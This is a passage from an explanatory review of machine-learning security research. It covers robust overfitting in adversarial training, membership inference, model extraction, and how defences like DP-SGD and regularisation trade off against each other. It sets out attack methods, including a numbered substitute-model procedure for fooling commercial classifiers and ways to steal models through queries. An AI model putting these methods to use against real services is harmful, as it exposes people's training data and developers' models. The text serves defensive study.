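Some training images may do more of this damage than others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. The easiest images in each class looked much alike, while the hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

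They then trained networks on sets of 10,000 images. Robust error on the test set rose late in training with randomly selected images, but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the overfitting was more severe and adversarial training failed. Ordinary training on the hardest images caused no comparable trouble, so the difficulty comes from combining hard images with the requirement that the network be robust around each of them.

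A network trained on all the images fitted the easy ones first. Its loss on the hard ones fell fastest late in training, just as robust test error was rising. The timing alone is weak evidence, since many things change late in training, but together with the experiment on subsets it makes a good case.

Hard images are still worth including, though. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that adding progressively harder ones helped, provided that training stopped early. As with Feldman's rare examples, the learning algorithm can't separate the useful ones from the useless ones. Perhaps long training eventually makes the network fit mislabelled images too, and so become less robust on others.

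Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, show that the generalisation gap under adversarial training equals an ordinary generalisation gap plus a positive term due to the adversary. This is a reason to expect a larger gap, but it does not by itself explain why test error would rise as training continues. They also propose a different training loss that accounts for the training set being only a sample. When they repeated the experiments of Rice and colleagues with this loss, robust overfitting largely disappeared.

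In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that some networks can fit the training set perfectly under attack and still resist attacks on new data well, if the classes are far enough apart, the data is relatively clean and the attacker can make only small changes to the inputs. Even these networks do worse on new data when it is attacked than when it isn't. The proof constructs the networks directly, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find them.

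### What narrowed the gap

If a shortage of data is part of the problem, more images should help. Rice and colleagues tested this by adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier rather than by hand. Combined with early stopping, the extra images cut the small network's robust error from about 47% to 40.2%. No other method they tested improved significantly on early stopping.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and others went much further in the same direction, training large networks on a huge number of artificial images from a generative model. They reported about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, up from 47% in 2018. The 2024 figure is still far below what networks achieve on unaltered images, and the researchers estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with further scaling.

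### Resistance as a sign of membership

If a network resists attack on its training images more often than on new ones, a membership attacker can exploit the difference. Yeom and colleagues describe an attacker who takes the example in question and searches for an allowed change that makes the model get it wrong. If the search fails, the attacker says "member". Theorem 8 gives the score of an attacker whose search always finds such a change when one exists:

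membership advantage = robust generalisation gap

The proof is the same as for Theorem 2, with robust loss in place of ordinary loss. The true positive rate is the share of training examples on which the model is robust, and the false positive rate is the share of new examples on which it is robust.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has the following accuracies:

| | Training data | New data | Gap |
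|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| Under a perfect attack | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

An attacker who only checks whether the model gets the unaltered example right has an advantage of 0.08. One who checks for robustness has a true positive rate of 0.90, a false positive rate of 0.60 and an advantage of 0.30.

Real searches miss some of the changes that would work. If this one finds only 80% of them, the attacker will label 92% of members (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) and 68% of non-members (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) as members. The advantage falls to 0.24, which is still three times that of the simpler check.

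Yeom and colleagues tried this on networks they had adversarially trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a face dataset, using PGD for the search. In many settings, checking for robustness beat the simpler check. On CIFAR-100 it was not significantly better and sometimes did worse, because the networks hadn't learned to resist attack even on their training images. It also did badly when each pixel could change by up to half its full range, because an attacker can then turn any picture uniformly grey, so no network can be robust.

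A second attack, which needed only one shadow model, measured an example's distance from the nearest wrong answer in three ways and fed the distances to a simple classifier. It did better still on CIFAR-10 and on the faces, where its advantage was around 0.8 in many settings, equivalent to 90% accuracy. The face collection had only 1,560 pictures of 12 people, and the target network trained on a quarter of them. Heavy overfitting is unsurprising with so few images, and the result may be weak evidence about face recognition systems trained on millions.

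Both attacks used PGD to calculate changes to the input from the model's gradients, so they needed more access than a service that only returns answers would give.

### Is robustness or the gap to blame?

Song and colleagues studied the same question independently, with larger training sets for some tasks. Their attackers guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold, either on the original input or on an altered one. They chose the threshold that worked best, which makes the attacks look slightly stronger than they would be in practice. The table gives the better attack in each case, with advantage multiplied by 100 to compare with the gaps. The last task is to recognise people's activities from smartphone sensors.

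| Data | Training | Ordinary gap | Robust gap | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 12.7 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Adversarial | 9.1 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 1.8 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Yale Face | Adversarial | 3.2 | 21.4 | 37.7 |
| Phone sensors | Ordinary | 3.4 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
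| Phone sensors | Adversarial | 3.6 | 18.7 | 20.3 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled or tripled the attack's advantage on all four tasks. On three of them, the advantage against the adversarially trained model was close to that model's robust gap, so using exact confidence scores added little to what Theorem 8 would predict.

An attacker can also benefit without altering any images. On CIFAR-10, the model's confidence on the original images alone gave an advantage of 49.8, almost as much as the attack with altered images and about four times the ordinary accuracy gap. A regulator who compared only training and test accuracy would miss most of this leakage.

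Song and colleagues also tested memorisation directly. They deleted 60 CIFAR-10 training images, ten at a time, retrained the networks and measured how much their confidence on the deleted images changed. Confidence changed more in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one. This fits their explanation that the adversarially trained network learns to keep its answer constant in a small region around each training image, which gives every image more influence.

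The robust gap and the membership advantage both rose with the amount of adversarial training. When Song and colleagues altered none, half, three-quarters or all of the CIFAR-10 training images, the gap was 0, 33, 43 and 49 points, and the advantage was 15, 34, 44 and 51. Training against larger changes to the images also increased both. But each step also made the network more robust, so these experiments can't show whether the robustness or the wider gap caused the leak.

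One tested remedy adds a term to the training loss that encourages a network to treat original and altered images alike. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised test accuracy under attack from 68% to 79% and cut the robust gap from 29 points to 3. The membership advantage also fell from 29 to 3, well below that of the ordinary network. The network became harder to fool and leaked less, but lost about four points of accuracy on unaltered test images. On Yale Face, the same remedy halved the robust gap to 11 points, but reduced the membership advantage only from 38 to 26.

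Results for three other defences are consistent with this. These defences train a network using a guaranteed upper limit on its loss under attack, instead of searching for harmful changes to the input. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting networks fitted their training data poorly, had robust gaps of about 4 points or less and leaked less than the ordinary network. Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences they studied increase the risk to privacy, but on this dataset only three of them did.

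So the privacy leak seems to come mainly from robustness that doesn't generalise, rather than from robustness itself. If that is right, stopping adversarial training early should also help privacy, because the later epochs raise accuracy under attack on the training set but lower it on new data. Networks trained on far more images should also leak less about each one. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy would persist with later defences.

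Both studies also predate LiRA and score their attacks by average success, which can hide large differences between examples. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Song and colleagues' strongest attack was right 91% of the time on cats but 69% on cars. Neither study measured how many training images an attacker could identify at a very low false positive rate, so the extra risk to the most exposed individuals could be much larger or smaller than these averages suggest.

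## Does a defence against one attack help against the others?

No common defence has clearly helped against all three of membership inference, model extraction and evasion. Adversarial training, for example, makes evasion harder but often makes the model leak more about its training data. An attacker who has copied a model, however, can use the copy to prepare both of the other attacks.

### Using a copy to fool the original

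The strongest evasion attacks need the gradient of the target model's loss, which a service does not reveal if it returns only labels. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the copy's gradient instead, and hope that an input that fools the copy also fools the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this method against commercial services:

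1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and record the labels the target gives them.
2. Train a copy on these labels.
3. Use the copy's gradient to shift each image a small step in a direction that changes the copy's output quickly, and add the shifted images to the collection.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, then go back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, make adversarial examples that fool the copy and send them to the target.

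Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The shifted images help the attacker find where the target's answer changes. When Papernot and colleagues sent random noise instead, their copies failed to learn.

A neural network hosted by the online service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples made using logistic regression copies. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two rates and says the attacks took 800 queries. These figures are ten years old, so they are a poor guide to current services. But the attacks show why hiding or distorting the target's gradient isn't enough, since the attacker uses the copy's gradient instead.

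The method needs a copy whose decision boundary is close to the target's, but it doesn't need an overfitted target. Someone who solves for the weights of a logistic regression can compute its exact gradient, however well the model generalises.

### Using a copy to find training records

An attacker can also use a copy of the model for membership inference. When a service returns only labels, an attacker can measure how much a record must be altered before its label changes. Training records usually need a larger alteration. Measuring this takes about 10,000 queries per record, so testing 100 people takes about a million queries.

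In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) use the queries to build a copy of the model, then measure the changes on the copy, so testing more records takes no extra queries. (Their formula labels records that need a small change as members, which is probably a mistake.) The table gives their results on location, shopping and hospital records. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Queries used for the copy | Copy's agreement with the target | AUC using the copy | AUC using the target |
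|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47% | 0.590 | 0.892 |
| Location | 10,000 | 77% | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Location | 100,000 | 91% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Shopping | 1,000,000 | 96% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Hospital | 1,000,000 | 89% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

A good copy of the target model reveals almost as much about which records were in the target's training set as the target does, even though the attacker never had that set. The attacker needs some realistic data to start with, about a tenth as many records as the target trained on.

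Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted all three target models, which had training accuracies close to 100% and test accuracies between 54% and 66%. Their results show that heavy overfitting doesn't stop a patient attacker from making a useful copy. They can't show whether a copy would expose the training records of a model whose training and test accuracies are close.

### Regularisation and early stopping

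The same paper tests three defences on the location data: a penalty on large parameters, dropout (which switches off random units during training), and DP-SGD. It is unusual in measuring both membership inference and extraction. The table shows the strongest setting of each defence.

| Defence | Test accuracy | AUC using the target | Copy's agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 0.892 | 91.3% |
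| Penalty on large parameters | 66.6% | 0.831 | 91.6% |
| Dropout | 61.3% | 0.850 | 92.7% |
| DP-SGD (ε = 20) | 60.0% | 0.764 | 85.4% |

The penalty narrowed the accuracy gap from about 39 points to 33 at most, and membership inference became less successful. If less overfitting made a model easier to copy, agreement should have risen, but it hardly changed. Oksuz and colleagues report that the penalty reduces agreement, but they compare the copy with the undefended model, which isn't the one the attacker is trying to match.

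This result comes from one dataset and one small type of network, so it doesn't refute the image experiments of Liu and colleagues, where more overfitted targets were harder to copy. But it suggests that a developer can reduce overfitting without making the model noticeably easier to steal. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised models were harder to fool with evasion attacks than weakly regularised ones of the same type.

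Early stopping involves a clearer trade-off. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shorter training hindered membership inference but made models easier to copy. Rice and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training early reduced robust error. However, developers usually stop when test performance stops improving, which would have been too late to protect some of the MNIST images that Long and colleagues tested.

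### DP-SGD

DP-SGD reduced membership inference more than the other two defences did. This is an experimental result that the formal guarantee does not explain, because at ε = 20 the theoretical limits on membership advantage allow almost any value. A stronger attack might therefore reverse some of the reduction.

Copies of the DP-SGD models agreed with their targets about six points less often than copies of the undefended model. Liu and colleagues had mixed results, with agreement falling clearly only where the target lost a lot of accuracy. Here test accuracy fell by less than a point, so lost accuracy can't explain the drop in agreement. The amount of noise doesn't seem to matter much either, because agreement stayed at 85% to 86% for every setting from ε = 20 to ε = 200. Clipping the gradients may make a model harder to match, but nobody has isolated that effect here.

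The evidence on whether DP-SGD helps against evasion also conflicts. According to *SoK*, DP-SGD can leave training examples closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change is enough to fool the model. Some models trained this way appear robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, and attacks that don't need gradients still work. But *SoK* also cites work by Bu and Zhang in which certain DP-SGD settings produced models that resisted attack.

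### Copying a robust model

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, asked whether adversarial training also makes a model easier to copy.

They trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For the robust versions, they made adversarial examples from the training images, added them to the training set and trained again. They made these examples with PGD, which takes many small steps, and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step.

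The attacker knew neither the target's design nor its training data. To copy the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, the attacker sent up to 50,000 unrelated photographs from ImageNet and trained a different type of network on the returned probabilities. For MNIST, the attacker sent pictures of clothes. The table gives agreement on SVHN for some of the targets. The number after each method is the size of the changes used in training.

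| Target | Target's test accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| FGSM, 0.10 | 96.4% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| FGSM, 0.15 | 96.4% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 96.4% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 87.4% |
| PGD, 0.10 | 96.5% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 86.3% |

The copies' accuracy was always within a point of their agreement. With few queries, the robust targets were easier to copy, by as much as eight points. With 50,000 queries, the largest difference was 2.5 points, and one robust target was very slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Khaled and colleagues report gains of up to 1.2 times across all their tests, though the largest on SVHN was about 1.14 times.

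Overfitting can hardly explain these differences, because all the SVHN targets had test accuracies above 96%, which limits the gap between training and test accuracy to less than four points. *SoK* suggests instead that a robust model gives similar answers to neighbouring inputs, so an attacker learns about a larger region from each query. This would fit the finding that the advantage is greatest when queries are scarce.

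The experiment has some weaknesses. Adding ready-made adversarial examples to the training set appears to be milder than finding new ones at every step, which may be why the robust targets lost no accuracy. For changes of size 0.03, the results for the two training methods are identical to two decimal places at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which looks like a copying error.

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of ordinary targets. The thief may therefore benefit from the owner's defence. However, the adversarial examples seem to have come from attacks on the targets. Attacks using the copy's own gradient would be a harder test, and the copies might do much worse.

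Waheed and colleagues repeated the comparison with different strengths of adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training may make extraction easier, because agreement was higher with the strongest training than with the weakest on all four datasets. That experiment has no agreement figures for ordinary targets. The table's figures for those come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so the comparison is only approximate. The Census data are records of people's income, and LFW is a collection of face photographs.

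| Data | Ordinary training | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| FMNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Agreement was lower with weak adversarial training than with ordinary training on every dataset, which weakens the claim that robust models are easier to copy. The 99.7% agreement on LFW is also suspicious, because that target's test accuracy had dropped to 66%. A target that gave the same answer for nearly every face would be trivial to copy and would produce numbers like these.

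### Is there a common cause?

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie the side effects of defences. A defence may increase, reduce or depend on either one, which can change the model's exposure to other attacks.

To predict a side effect, they look for factors that connect a defence to an attack, such as the size of the model or the distance from training examples to the decision boundary. DP-SGD reduces that distance, and evasion is easier when the distance is small, so they predict that DP-SGD makes evasion easier.

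The factors can lead to opposite predictions. Adversarial training moves most training examples away from the decision boundary, which should make membership inference harder, but it also widens the gap between how the model treats training examples and new ones, which should make membership inference easier. Whoever makes the prediction has to decide which factor has the larger effect. The predictions match most published results, but this is weak support because someone who already knows the result can choose the factor that fits.

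New predictions are a better test, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tried two. They correctly predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's attributes from its outputs, and that the effect would disappear when there were more attributes to reconstruct.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also predicted that explanations of a model's decisions would reveal the make-up of its training set. An attacker used only the explanations to try to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. The attacker was right 48% to 53% of the time against the smallest of four networks, about the same as guessing, and 70% to 74% of the time against the largest. All four networks had similar test accuracy and nearly perfect training accuracy, so the generalisation gap can't explain the difference. They attribute the difference to larger networks memorising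 more, but they didn't measure memorisation in this test.

Neither test involved membership inference, model extraction or evasion. The framework has only one factor for extraction, model size, and *SoK* acknowledges that this is not enough to predict the effect of adversarial training. It also lists the effect of differential privacy on extraction as unexplored, although Liu and colleagues had already measured it.

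Waheed and colleagues later tested another combination from the unexplored list. They removed outliers from the training data, which is a defence against poisoned examples, and then copied the model. On CIFAR-10, removing 40% of the data lowered the target's accuracy from 84% to 71%, but lowered the copy's agreement with the target only from 87% to 84%. They conclude that side effects depend so much on the dataset, model and settings that developers have to measure them directly.

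Defences can also interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) discusses watermarking, in which an owner trains a model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs and later checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. Watermarking relies on the model memorising the secret inputs, which adversarial training and DP-SGD both discourage. Reducing memorisation to protect privacy may therefore make it harder to prove that someone stole the model.

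One rule predicts that two defences will conflict if the later one undoes the earlier one or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. In tests of 30 new combinations, its balanced accuracy was 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler rule, which assumes that defences work together if they act at different stages of development, scored 36%.

### What to infer from the gap

The table shows the evidence on each defence. "Helps" means the defence made the attack less successful, "harms" means it made the attack more successful, and "mixed" means the results conflict or show no clear effect.

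| Defence | Membership inference | Model extraction | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Helps: Shokri and colleagues; Oksuz and colleagues | Mixed: Oksuz and colleagues | Helps: Demontis and colleagues |
| Early stopping | Helps if early enough: Liu and colleagues; Long and colleagues | Harms: Liu and colleagues | Helps during adversarial training: Rice and colleagues |
| DP-SGD | Helps: Liu and colleagues; Oksuz and colleagues | Mixed: Liu and colleagues; Oksuz and colleagues | Mixed: *SoK* |
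| Adversarial training | Usually harms: Yeom and colleagues; Song and colleagues | Mixed: Khaled and colleagues; Waheed and colleagues | Helps: Song and colleagues; Rice and colleagues |

Suppose a developer measures 99% accuracy on the training data and 80% on 1,000 new examples. The gap is 19 points, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. An attacker who infers membership only from whether the model's label is correct therefore has a membership advantage of about 0.19. Withholding confidence scores won't change that, because this attacker doesn't use them.

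If a penalty on large parameters then narrows the gap to 5 points, that attacker's advantage falls to about 0.05. A stronger attack such as LiRA may not have lost as much advantage, and some individual records may still be badly exposed. To find out, the developer would have to run the stronger attack and count how many training records it identifies at a very low false positive rate.

The number of queries a thief would need to copy a model depends on the type of model, the thief's data and what the service returns. The developer can't estimate this number from the generalisation gap, and has to try copying the model under realistic limits. The developer also needs the robust error itself, because neither the ordinary gap nor the robust gap shows how easy the model is to fool.
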